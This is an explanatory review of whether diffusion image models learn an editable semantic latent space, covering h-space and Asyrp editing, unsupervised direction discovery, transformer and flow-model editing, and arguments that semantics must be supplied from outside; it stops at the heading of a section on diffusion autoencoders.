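# Do diffusion models learn a semantic latent space that can be edited and reused?

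## How diffusion models work and what counts as a semantic latent space

A diffusion model is a generative model, usually of images or video, that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Engineers mix a known amount of noise into real images and train a neural network, the denoiser, solely to predict that noise. This task doesn't explicitly require the network to identify objects, attributes or depth, yet the finished models draw faces with matching eyes and rooms in plausible perspective. The network's weights must therefore encode some knowledge of how scenes fit together, though researchers disagree about the form it takes.

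A semantic latent space is a set of internal variables in which directions correspond to meaningful properties of the image. Moving in one direction would age a face, and moving in another would make it smile. If a diffusion model had such a space, people could edit pictures by shifting a few numbers, and might reuse the same variables to recognise or measure what a picture shows. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models and their flow-based relatives as the dominant approach to generative modelling, so whether they learn such a space has some practical importance.

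### Noising, denoising and inversion

The noising half of the process involves no learning. Write x₀ for the clean image, ε for random noise from a standard normal distribution, and αₜ for the fraction of signal that survives at timestep t. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, give the noisy image as

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The signal fraction falls from 1 (an untouched image) towards 0 (pure noise) as the timestep increases. Each timestep has a fixed noise level, so "timestep" and "noise level" are interchangeable. For example, suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.8, the signal fraction is 0.64 and the noise draw is 0.5. The square roots of 0.64 and the remaining 0.36 are 0.8 and 0.6, so the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94.

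The denoiser receives xₜ and t and returns a prediction of the noise, ε̂. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained it to minimise the average squared error

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

over training images, noise draws and timesteps, with 1,000 timesteps and one network for all of them. They had derived a more complicated loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, and then dropped its weights. The simpler loss puts less emphasis on almost-clean images and more on heavily noised ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the change brought the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a gap between the statistics of generated and real images, lower being better) from 13.51 down to 3.17. The shift of emphasis may bear on semantics too: local texture is often enough to clean up faint noise, while an image that is mostly noise calls for some grasp of what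 the picture contains.

Anyone who knows the predicted noise can solve the first formula for the clean image. The result is the clean-sample estimate, the denoiser's guess, at one step, of the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.4 for the pixel above, where the true noise was 0.5. The estimate is (0.94 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.875, against a true value of 0.8. The formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √(1 − αₜ)/√αₜ, which is 0.75 here but about 10 when only one percent of the signal remains. Early estimates are therefore inaccurate, and they also look blurred because the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all the images that could have produced the noisy one.

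Some denoisers predict the clean image directly, or a mixture of image and noise called the velocity. Fuest, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning*, note that predicting the clean image works better on very noisy inputs, while predicting the noise works better near the end of denoising. Many recent systems use flow matching, which mixes image and noise along a straight line. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, describe the version used in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1. The noisy sample is (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · ε, with σ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x₀. Subtracting σ times that prediction from the noisy sample also gives an estimate of the clean sample, so we can treat flow-matching models as diffusion models here.

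Generation runs the process from noise to image. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues injects fresh random noise at each step, so the same starting point can lead to very different pictures. Song and colleagues removed the randomness. Their deterministic step takes the clean-sample estimate and mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next, lower level:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂

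If the next signal fraction is 0.9216, the example pixel becomes 0.96 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.952. Over many steps, the picture goes from coarse structure to fine detail, as described in the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

When sampling has no randomness, the starting noise determines the image, and running the sampler backwards can find the noise that would generate a given photograph. This is called inversion, and most editing of real pictures depends on it. Inversion is more accurate with more steps. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical error per pixel is therefore about 12 percent of the full range with 10 steps and 1 percent with 1,000.

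### The networks

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net as their denoiser. Its first half shrinks the image layer by layer to a small grid, called the bottleneck, and its second half expands the grid back to full size. Skip connections link layers of equal resolution in the two halves, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. The bottleneck is therefore an obvious place to look for semantic information.

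A diffusion transformer (DiT) has no bottleneck like the U-Net's. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut the input into small patches, turned each patch into a token (a fixed-length vector), and passed the tokens through a stack of equal-width blocks. Each block rescales and shifts its activations according to the timestep and class label. Their largest model has 28 blocks of width 1,152. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes diffusion transformers and their variants as a dominant family of current architectures, so findings about U-Net bottlenecks do not automatically apply to the systems people now use.

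Most large diffusion models denoise a compressed code instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and restores it, and then trained the diffusion model on the compressed code. This code is called the VAE latent, after the variational autoencoder. They intended the autoencoder to remove imperceptible detail and the diffusion model to learn what they call the semantic and conceptual composition of the data. For a 256 × 256 colour image, Peebles and Xie used a code of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers, 48 times fewer than the number of pixel values.

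The division has since become less clear. *Lens* (2026), a report on a text-to-image model from Microsoft, compares conventional autoencoders with newer "semantic" ones, whose codes carry more meaning. The semantic autoencoder from FLUX.2 gave the best images and the fastest training. If a model uses this autoencoder, some of the organisation researchers find in the denoiser may already have been present in the denoiser's input.

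Meaning also comes from the text prompt, which a separate language model, the text encoder, turns into a list of vectors. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the denoiser then applies cross-attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where the queries Q come from the image features and the keys K and values V come from the text. So each position in the image receives its own weighted mixture of the words. Newer transformers instead process text and image tokens side by side in every block. *Lens* takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters.

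An experiment by Abdulrahman and colleagues shows how much a text encoder can contribute. They froze the image generator of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and retrained only the encoder to imitate the effect of having a large language model rewrite the prompts. On prompts that require inference, such as a cherry tree in winter (bare branches, no blossom), the retrained encoder recovered 41 percent of the benefit of rewriting. The generator could already draw the right picture once its text input contained the right content. A picture that reflects a correct inference is therefore weak evidence that the denoiser, rather than the text encoder, made the inference.

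### Four things called "latent"

The word "latent" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a claim about one can easily pass for a claim about another.

One candidate is the starting noise, which has as many numbers as the image or VAE latent it will become. Song and colleagues blended the starting noises of two generated pictures and got sensible intermediate images, which suggested that the noise encodes high-level content. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) cites a later finding that noise recovered from an existing image by inversion reconstructs the image accurately but lacks high-level semantics and does not interpolate smoothly. Song and colleagues used randomly drawn noise instead, which may explain part of the disagreement. Blending two pictures is also easier than changing one named attribute. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic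 Latent Space*, report that adjusting the starting noise to fit a description distorts the image or produces the wrong edit.

A second meaning of "latent" is the VAE latent, a compressed image that is laid out on a grid like the original and exists before the denoiser runs.

Most of the dispute concerns the denoiser's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while making a prediction. Peebles and Xie's largest model, working on 256 tokens, produces about 8.3 million block outputs for one image at one timestep, and a different set at the next. Fuest and colleagues point out that diffusion models, unlike earlier generative models, have no fixed component that captures a representation of the data. Xu and colleagues locate the representations across layers, timesteps and attention heads, and the extraction method varies by task. Anyone who claims to have found a semantic space here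 therefore has to specify where it is and at which noise levels. The best-known candidate is h-space, the activations at the U-Net bottleneck across all timesteps.

Finally, "latent" can mean a code from an added encoder. Kwon and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Preechakul and others in which an encoder summarises an image as a vector and the denoiser takes that vector as an additional input. The vector carries semantic information by design. However, engineers must train the whole system from scratch, and its success is not evidence about what an ordinary denoiser learns.

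### The precedent of GANs

The expectation that a generator should have one editable space comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion. A GAN turns a single random vector, often of 512 numbers, into an image in one pass, so everything that differs between images has to be in that vector.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, fitted a flat boundary through the vector space for each of five attributes (pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses) to separate faces with the attribute from faces without it. The boundaries classified over 95 percent of faces correctly when the attribute was clear-cut, and between 75 and 90 percent of all 480,000 random samples. To edit a face, they moved its vector z along the direction n perpendicular to a boundary, to z + an, where a sets the strength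 of the edit, and the attribute changed gradually. Attributes that go together in the data, such as age and eyeglasses, changed together until the researchers subtracted the overlap between their directions. A face moved too far along a direction no longer looked like the same person.

In a GAN's latent space, a single direction could be used both to detect an attribute and to change it, and the same direction worked on many faces. But Kwon and colleagues explain that finding the exact vector for a real photograph is often hard, and that the attempt produces unexpected changes in appearance. Diffusion models invert real photographs almost perfectly, so researchers looked for a similar space in them that would combine this accuracy with the GAN's ease of editing.

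### Four tests

Reading and editing went together in the GAN, but a diffusion model may allow one without the other. The claim that it "has a semantic latent space" therefore combines several claims that need separate tests.

| Test | How researchers apply it |
|---|---|
| Read-out | Fit a simple function that recovers a property from the activations |
| Consistent editing | Add the same shift to the activations of many images, and check that the same property changes in each and little else does |
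| Use by the model | Remove or alter the trace of the property in the activations, and check whether the model's own output depends on it |
| Service to other tasks | Give the frozen activations to a system for segmentation, recognition or another task, and compare them with those of other networks |

The usual tool for read-out is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained on frozen activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure a network at many places without changing it. A probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from the activations h, and only W and b are trainable. No layer can add information about the input, so a good score means that the layer represents the property in a form that is easy to extract. Random layers can also make a property easier to extract. In Alain and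 Bengio's untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, they cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A probe result for a denoiser therefore needs a baseline, such as the same network before training.

A network may not use a property that researchers can read out of its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

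Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect a language model's answers to true-or-false questions. They identified features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Only about 12 percent of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. The overlap is still far above chance, so a probe is a usable first guide to where to intervene.

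The best layer for reading a property may also differ from the best layer for editing it. In a language model that also handles images and sound, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports the highest probe accuracy at layer 27 but the strongest effect from shifting activations at layer 20. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, proposes a direct check in which researchers shift the activation along the probe's own direction until the probe returns the value for a changed situation, then see whether the robot's actions change to match. These experiments show that gaps between reading and editing occur in trained networks, but none used an image generator, so the size of the gaps in a denoiser would have to be measured separately.

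Consistent editing also does not show whether the model uses the property. A researcher who searches for a shift that makes faces smile will accept any shift that works, including one that pushes the activations into a region they never reach in normal generation. The model may produce smiles differently when no shift is applied. Conversely, a denoiser might depend on head pose at every step but encode it differently for each image, so that no single shift would edit pose across images.

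Usefulness for other tasks is the most independent of the four. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder (a network that learns to represent images without labels), supplies features for many vision tasks but doesn't generate images that could be edited. Conversely, a direction that reliably adds a smile to portraits may not help estimate depth in a street scene. A successful probe also guarantees little here, because it shows only that one property is accessible for images like those used to fit it. A new task may need several properties at once, tied to exact positions, on unfamiliar images.

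Three views of diffusion models have formed around these tests. Kwon and colleagues hold that a trained denoiser already contains a semantic space, and researchers only have to find the right place to intervene. Others think denoising leaves the semantic structure too weak, so engineers should supply it from outside. They can do this by adding an encoder or through representation alignment, which trains a denoiser so that its activations match those of a pretrained encoder. Xu and colleagues describe alignment as compensation for "inherent semantic deficiencies". The third view is that learning to generate images is a general pretraining for vision, valuable because the activations can be used for other tasks. Fuest and colleagues class diffusion models as a form of self-supervised learning, since they can learn without labels. These views can overlap. Someone who wants to add structure from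 outside can accept that h-space can be used to edit faces and frozen features to segment objects, and still argue that a denoiser aligned with a good pretrained encoder does both better.

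## The case that a trained diffusion model already contains an editable semantic space

Kwon and colleagues introduced h-space and a method for editing in it, Asyrp (short for "asymmetric reverse process"). Asyrp edits a picture by adding a shift to a trained denoiser's bottleneck activations during generation, without changing any of the denoiser's weights. The same shift can make many different faces smile, which is part of the researchers' evidence that the trained model already contained the space.

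### Why simple edits cancel out

Changing the starting noise is the simplest edit, but it tends to distort the picture, and useful directions are hard to find in the noise. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) computes a smile direction by subtracting the codes of unsmiling faces from those of smiling ones and averaging the differences. A few labelled examples were enough at the network's bottleneck, but getting a similar result from the starting noise took more than 200.

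Another option is to shift the noise that the denoiser predicts at each step. However, the deterministic sampler uses this prediction twice, once for the clean-sample estimate and once when it mixes noise back in. If we add a shift d to the prediction, the next noisy image changes by

Δxₜ₋₁ = −√αₜ₋₁ · (√(1 − αₜ)/√αₜ) · d + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · d

Suppose an edit adds d to the predicted noise everywhere it is used in a denoising step, and the signal fraction rises from 0.64 to 0.7225 in that step. The clean-sample term changes by −0.85 × 0.75 × d, or about −0.64d, and the added-noise term changes by about +0.53d, leaving a net change of only −0.11d. Kwon and colleagues prove that this net change becomes negligible for a single step when steps are small. When they added random noise to the prediction in both terms, the finished image looked identical to the original.

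Asyrp avoids the cancellation by treating the two terms differently. It computes the clean-sample estimate from the shifted prediction, but adds back the original predicted noise:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(shifted) + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂(original)

In the example, the next image now moves by −0.64d, almost six times as far. This requires a second pass through the denoiser at every edited step.

The cancellation is less complete than the proof implies, because small remainders add up when the shift points the same way at every step. Between signal fractions of 0.36 and 0.64, a constant shift d moves the image by about −0.47d in total, whether the sampler takes ten steps or a thousand. This estimate ignores how the denoiser reacts to the altered image. Random shifts largely average out, which may be why the test with random noise showed no effect. Haas and colleagues put their shifts into both terms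 and, after adjusting the strength, got edits very similar to those from the asymmetric step. The asymmetric step therefore amplifies edits in h-space but isn't required for them.

### How Asyrp learns a shift

Kwon and colleagues first tried optimising the shift to the predicted noise directly, using the asymmetric step, but a shift that worked on one face distorted others. They then tried shifting the U-Net's bottleneck instead, where a 256 × 256 picture has become an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. Among the other layers, shifting the first six hardly changed the picture, the two next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and later layers produced severe artefacts.

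To find a shift that adds a smile, they use CLIP, a pair of networks that place pictures and captions in a common space. Let ΔT be the difference between CLIP's codes for "smiling face" and "face", and ΔI the difference between its codes for the edited and original clean-sample estimates. The training loss is

L = λ₁ · [1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)] + λ₂ · |x̂₀(edited) − x̂₀(original)|

The first part is small when the picture changes in the same direction as the caption. The second penalises all pixel changes, which discourages unnecessary ones.

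Optimising a separate shift for each timestep is slow, so they train a small two-layer network that takes the bottleneck activations and the timestep and outputs the shift. Each attribute needs its own network, which takes about 20 minutes to train on 1,000 images with three graphics cards. Editing a photograph of a face then has four stages:

1. Invert the photograph to find its starting noise.
2. Denoise from timestep 1,000 down to a chosen point, t_edit, adding the shift at each step and using the asymmetric formula.
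3. Denoise normally down to timestep 167.
4. Inject fresh random noise during the remaining steps, which sharpens fine detail.

Editing stops at timestep t_edit. If the editing interval is too short, little changes, and if it is too long, the picture degrades. Kwon and colleagues set t_edit to the point where the clean-sample estimate is close enough to the original photograph on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The threshold is 0.33 multiplied by the similarity between the two captions, so bigger changes get longer intervals. A smile edit stops at timestep 513, a Pixar-style edit at 446 and a Frida Kahlo self-portrait at 321.

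### How the shifts behave

The small network receives each image's own activations, so it could output an entirely different shift for every face, in which case its success would be poor evidence for a shared direction. Kwon and colleagues therefore averaged the shifts from 20 images and applied the average to others, with almost identical results. A shift optimised on a single face also made other faces smile.

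Scaling a shift changes the strength of the edit, and reversing its sign produces the opposite change, although training included no negative values. Adding the shifts for several attributes changes all of them together. A single average over the whole editing interval can replace the separate shifts at each step, with slight differences in details such as hair. The shifts are less consistent for edits far from the training data, and individual shifts move further from the average as generation proceeds. The evidence for these properties is mainly example pictures, so it is hard to know how often they fail to hold.

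In a more systematic study, Kwon and colleagues asked 80 participants to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 94.92 percent of comparisons for ordinary face edits (smiling and sad), 63.13 percent for styles outside the training data (Pixar and Neanderthal) and 76.81 percent for churches. One caveat to the largest margin is that Kwon and colleagues trained the DiffusionCLIP models for smiling and sad faces themselves, because no official ones existed. They used official models for the other two groups, where the margins were smaller.

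An automatic measure gave a different ranking. Kwon and colleagues measured how well each edit preserved the layout of facial regions, and DiffusionCLIP scored higher than Asyrp on all five face attributes. They reply that a smile or a cartoon style should change the layout. That is reasonable for the Pixar edit, where DiffusionCLIP scored 89.91 percent and Asyrp scored 76.51 percent. It is less convincing for tanned skin, where the scores were 92.85 and 85.71 percent, because a tan shouldn't change the layout of a face.

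A more basic objection is that CLIP selected the shifts and so may have supplied their meaning, which better edits would not rule out. Asyrp strengthens this objection by turning churches into factories and department stores. The training set contains neither, so the denoiser cannot have learned a "factory" direction from pictures of factories. Shifts do transfer between images, which counts against the objection, but looking for directions without CLIP is a better test.

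### Directions found without captions

Haas and colleagues looked for editing directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every timestep, and ran PCA on each timestep separately. They then joined the first components from all timesteps into one editing direction, the second components into another, and so on. Several of the leading directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length had little effect, and longer random directions degraded the picture.

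This calculation used no captions or labels, so CLIP cannot explain the result. The directions of greatest variation came from the denoiser alone, and some of them correspond to properties that people recognise, although people had to look at the edits to name them.

PCA mostly finds changes to the whole face. To find changes to smaller areas, Haas and colleagues looked for the directions at the bottleneck that most affect the predicted noise for a single image. The Jacobian J = ∂ε̂/∂h describes how each bottleneck value affects each output value, but for a 256 × 256 colour image it has about six billion entries, too many to work with directly. They started with random directions, calculated their effect on the output, used automatic differentiation to map that effect back to the bottleneck, and made the resulting directions perpendicular. Repeating these steps gave the directions with the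 greatest effect without storing the matrix. Some of these directions opened or closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they produced similar changes when applied to other faces.

These examples show that interpretable directions exist, but not how common they are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) come closest to answering that in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*. They generate two images from the same noise, one of them with a shift of random type and strength. A second network is trained to identify the shift and its strength, which favours shifts with distinct effects. A third network is trained to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones, which keeps the shifts from ruining the image. Without the third network, their method for handwritten digits turned every image into the same meaningless pattern.

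For a face model with 256 learned directions, the second network identified the right one 93 percent of the time. Human assessors gave the directions an average interpretability score of only 0.28, where 1 would mean everyone found every direction smooth, consistent and easy to interpret. Scores for the other datasets ranged from 0.31 for dogs to 0.52 for digits. The low averages are partly a result of the study's design, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately set out to learn more directions than they expected the data to contain, and a mark of 1 required consistency across eight examples. Even so, most directions that a machine can distinguish have no obvious meaning to people.

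Researchers have since looked for editing directions in other sources. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives them from the model's attention weights without generating any images, and *CASL* (2026) obtains bottleneck shifts from a sparse autoencoder. *SCALEX* (2025) points out that unsupervised methods based on PCA or Jacobians still need a person to inspect and interpret each direction, which makes large-scale analysis difficult.

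### The geometry of noisy images

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited the noisy image xₜ instead of the bottleneck. Ordinary distance is a poor guide here, because two noisy images can differ in most of their pixels and still lead to almost the same picture. They therefore measured a small change v by how far it moves the bottleneck activations:

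‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv, where J = ∂h/∂x

This is a pullback metric, which uses distances in one space to define distances in another. Comparing finished pictures would be more direct, but *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that this requires differentiating through every sampling step. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proposed a pullback metric for the full deterministic sampler and a statistical one for random sampling.

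With their metric, Park and colleagues find the change of unit length that moves the bottleneck most, then the strongest change perpendicular to it, and so on. The results form a "local basis" for that image, timestep and prompt. To edit a photograph, they invert it, denoise to a chosen timestep, calculate the basis, and move the noisy image once. Simply adding v can leave visible noise, so they use

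x̃ = x + γ · [ε̂(x + v) − ε̂(x)]

where γ sets the strength, and then denoise as usual. They do not know why this works better than adding v. Finding 50 directions takes three to four minutes on one graphics card, while three directions take about 10 seconds.

Random changes to the noisy image distorted the result. When Park and colleagues kept only the part of a random change that lay within the local basis, the picture stayed intact while its content, such as pose, changed. This supports the view that the denoiser responds most strongly to meaningful changes. It doesn't independently confirm that h-space is flat, because they assumed ordinary distance at the bottleneck, based on Kwon and colleagues' results.

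The local bases also change during generation. At the start, when the image is pure noise, the strongest directions affect coarse properties such as age or species. At 60 percent of the full noise schedule, they affect details such as facial expression or nose colour. The bases for different images are most alike at the start and then become less similar. To reuse one image's direction on another, Park and colleagues convert it to a bottleneck direction, project it onto the second image's local basis, and convert it back. This worked well at the start but poorly at the 60 percent point.

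The claim that one shift works on every image may hold only under certain conditions. Asyrp makes its edits early in generation, where Park and colleagues found the most agreement between images. But bottleneck directions calculated at later timesteps can still transfer if they are applied throughout generation, as in Haas and colleagues' work. Park and colleagues instead moved the noisy image at a single timestep, which is a harder test of whether the local structures match.

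In text-to-image models, the prompt also affects the directions. Park and colleagues tested 50 captions with Stable Diffusion and found that similar prompts produced similar local bases, and that the prompt's influence declined after about 70 percent of the schedule. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions added lion-like features. Some of the semantic structure in these models may therefore come from the text encoder, even when nobody uses CLIP to choose the edit.

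### Editing one part of a picture

Haas and colleagues could target the eyes by calculating the Jacobian for only that region of the output. However, a direction that strongly changes the eyes may also change everything else. Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, address this by dividing the picture into regions and splitting each region's Jacobian into two parts:

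J⁽ⁱ⁾ ≈ C⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾

The C parts share one set of bottleneck directions, which change several regions together. The directions in each region's A part are perpendicular to the shared ones and mainly affect that region. An iterative procedure estimates C, subtracts it, estimates each A from what remains, and repeats. Kouzelis and colleagues kept 30 shared directions and five for each region, then used the regional ones for editing.

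They tested four edits on 5,000 faces and divided the change outside the target region by the change inside it. For a smile, the ratio was 4.32 with Asyrp, 4.30 with the method of Haas and colleagues, and 2.73 with their own method. Their method also preserved identity better, scoring 0.78 on a face-recognition measure compared with 0.57 for Asyrp. They report using the same editing strength for every method, which could put some at a disadvantage. Even at the best ratio, the total change was greater outside the mouth than inside it, though it was spread over a much larger area.

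In *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) edit the noisy code directly, without using the bottleneck. They treat each channel of the code as a matrix and break it into patterns ranked by strength. To make a man look younger, they take one code from the prompt "A photo of a male person" and a second, at a noisier timestep, from "A photo of a young male person". They keep the strongest patterns of the first code, append the strongest patterns of the second in reverse order, and train a small network to set their weights. The combined code then replaces the first, and denoising continues with the original prompt.

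Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that the new patterns stay closer to the original than to the target. But in their proof they compare upper bounds on the two distances, which does not establish which distance is smaller. The target prompt also supplies the attribute, so a successful edit is weaker evidence for an existing semantic direction than the PCA results are.

### Where the space is less orderly

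Most of the convincing examples are portraits from datasets that place the eyes and mouth at nearly the same position in every picture. This alignment may matter more than it seems, because the bottleneck is still an 8 × 8 grid and a fixed shift adds particular values at particular places. A shift at the mouth will work on any face whose mouth is in the same cells, but windows have no equivalent shared position across photographs of different bedrooms.

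The results on less regular pictures fit this explanation. Haas and colleagues found directions for churches and bedrooms harder to interpret than those for faces. Kwon and colleagues found that h-space did not divide neatly into classes on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs. A single orange, a group of oranges and a slice of orange had different codes, and the researchers had to collect similar images before they could learn a shift. Park and colleagues found that local bases varied more between timesteps for ImageNet than for faces.

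Attributes that occur together in the training data are another problem. Haas and colleagues used an attribute classifier to find directions for five attributes, then measured the effect of each with CLIP. Three of the five original directions changed some other attribute more than the intended one. To correct this, they subtracted the overlap with the unwanted directions, as Shen and colleagues had done for GANs:

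v₁⊥₂ = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩/‖v₂‖²) · v₂

The intended attribute then changed most in all five cases, but the separation was not complete. Their results for adding glasses show both the improvement and a new side effect:

| Change in CLIP score when adding glasses | Original direction | After subtracting overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
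| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The corrected direction barely affected gender, but it changed the score for wearing a hat almost as much as the score for glasses. Park and colleagues, who used no labels, found similar entanglement. Their beard direction turned a woman into a man, presumably because few women in the data have beards.

The bottleneck also lacks part of the information needed to draw the picture. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two images and kept the noise fixed, features such as gender moved to the other picture while the background stayed. This is a simple form of content injection, which copies activations from one picture into the generation of another. The swap shows that the bottleneck strongly influences the main subject, while the noisy image and the skip connections carry much of the information about the rest of the picture. Kwon and colleagues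 likewise report that Asyrp seldom changes the overall style or peripheral objects.

*FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising the identity of faces, uses h-space partly because photographs can be inverted accurately. But good reconstruction doesn't ensure smooth editing. Inverted noise may differ from the random noise that models normally start with, and Kwon and colleagues found that shifts trained on inverted photographs made smaller changes and preserved more of the original content than shifts trained on random noise. In Stable Diffusion, Park and colleagues sometimes saw abrupt changes as they increased the strength of an edit, and edits at the noisiest timestep were often drastic and unexpected.

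### Transformers and flow models

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so they have no h-space in the original sense and no obvious place to apply a semantic shift. Park and colleagues left open whether transformer activations have the flat geometry that their method requires. The asymmetric step would still carry over. For example, when σ falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in a flow-matching model, a shift d to the predicted velocity normally moves the next sample by −0.1d, but it moves the sample by −0.3d if we apply it only to the clean-sample estimate.

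*Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching* (2023) proposes a counterpart to h-space called u-space, and describes editing there as controllable, accumulative and composable. This closely matches the scaling and addition that Kwon and colleagues reported, so u-space is the most direct evidence that some of h-space's properties also hold in models without a U-Net.

*FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) edits the outputs of attention layers in Flux, a newer, large flow-matching transformer. When a user supplies a keyword such as "truck", the method changes a car into a truck without a mask marking the car's position. The edited images include people, animals, cars and street scenes, a much wider range than the portraits in early work. However, the text prompt supplies the direction, so a version of the earlier objection about CLIP applies too.

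In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) rely less on a description of the edit. They start with a prompt such as "toy", examine the variety of images the model produces for it, and extract the main directions of variation as sliders that users can combine. They demonstrate this on Flux Schnell, a transformer, so interpretable directions are not limited to U-Nets. But the sliders are extracted for a particular prompt, so a direction that usefully changes toys may not have the same effect on portraits or landscapes.

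More recent editing methods often do without a reusable direction. *h-Flow* (2026) (where "h" refers to a mathematical transform and not to h-space) runs a flow model with two prompts and takes the difference between the predicted velocities:

Δ = v(xₜ, edited prompt) − v(xₜ, original prompt)

The method recalculates this difference as the image develops. According to *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), recent instruction-based editors are typically diffusion transformers that receive the source picture and the instruction as additional input at every step. They can edit a picture well even if no single direction has the same effect across images, so their success doesn't show whether transformers have anything like h-space.

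## The case that semantic structure has to be supplied from outside

The editable directions that Kwon, Haas and their colleagues found are a by-product of a loss that puts no extra weight on getting the subject of a picture right. Researchers who want to supply semantic structure from outside argue that a denoiser trained this way learns meaning late or weakly, or scatters it so that it is hard to read or edit. For example, *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) attributes slow training to a loss that favours fine detail over high-level meaning, and notes that leading generators typically need more than 500 passes through their training data.

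### Why reconstruction may teach the wrong features

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) offers a theory that would explain this. When an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, squared error is minimized by the same code PCA would choose, which keeps the directions along which the pixels vary most. In photographs, these directions mainly capture broad areas of light and colour. The shape of an ear may distinguish a fox from a dog, but it affects few pixels, so ignoring it adds little to the error.

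To test this, they discarded part of each picture before training an ordinary classifier. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, the classifier reached 45 percent accuracy when trained on only the highest-variance directions, which explained 90 percent of the pixel variance. It reached 55 percent when trained on only the lowest-variance directions, which explained about 20 percent. Datasets of pictures without backgrounds were an exception, presumably because the object accounts for most of their variation.

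An autoencoder also learns the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. It therefore learns the features that help recognition long after its reconstructions look good, and a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that it has learned them at all. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50 to almost 90 percent.

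They prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input, as diffusion models do, makes no difference to recognition in the linear case, whatever the noise's strength. The noise adds the same variance in every direction, so the directions that varied most still do. Hiding patches of the picture can help, and they point to masked autoencoders, whose accuracy on ImageNet rises from about 50 to 74 percent with masking.

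It is less clear how far this applies to diffusion models. The experiments used autoencoders, and the proof about noise covers only linear ones. A linear denoiser applies the same filter to every picture, whereas a deep one can adapt its estimate to what a heavily noised picture probably shows. Balestriero and LeCun also accept that a large enough autoencoder will eventually learn the features useful for recognition, so their argument is better evidence that autoencoders learn these features late than that they never learn them. Their autoencoders learn broad variations at the expense of informative detail, which differs from the usual criticism that denoising favors detail over meaning.

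### Diffusion autoencoders

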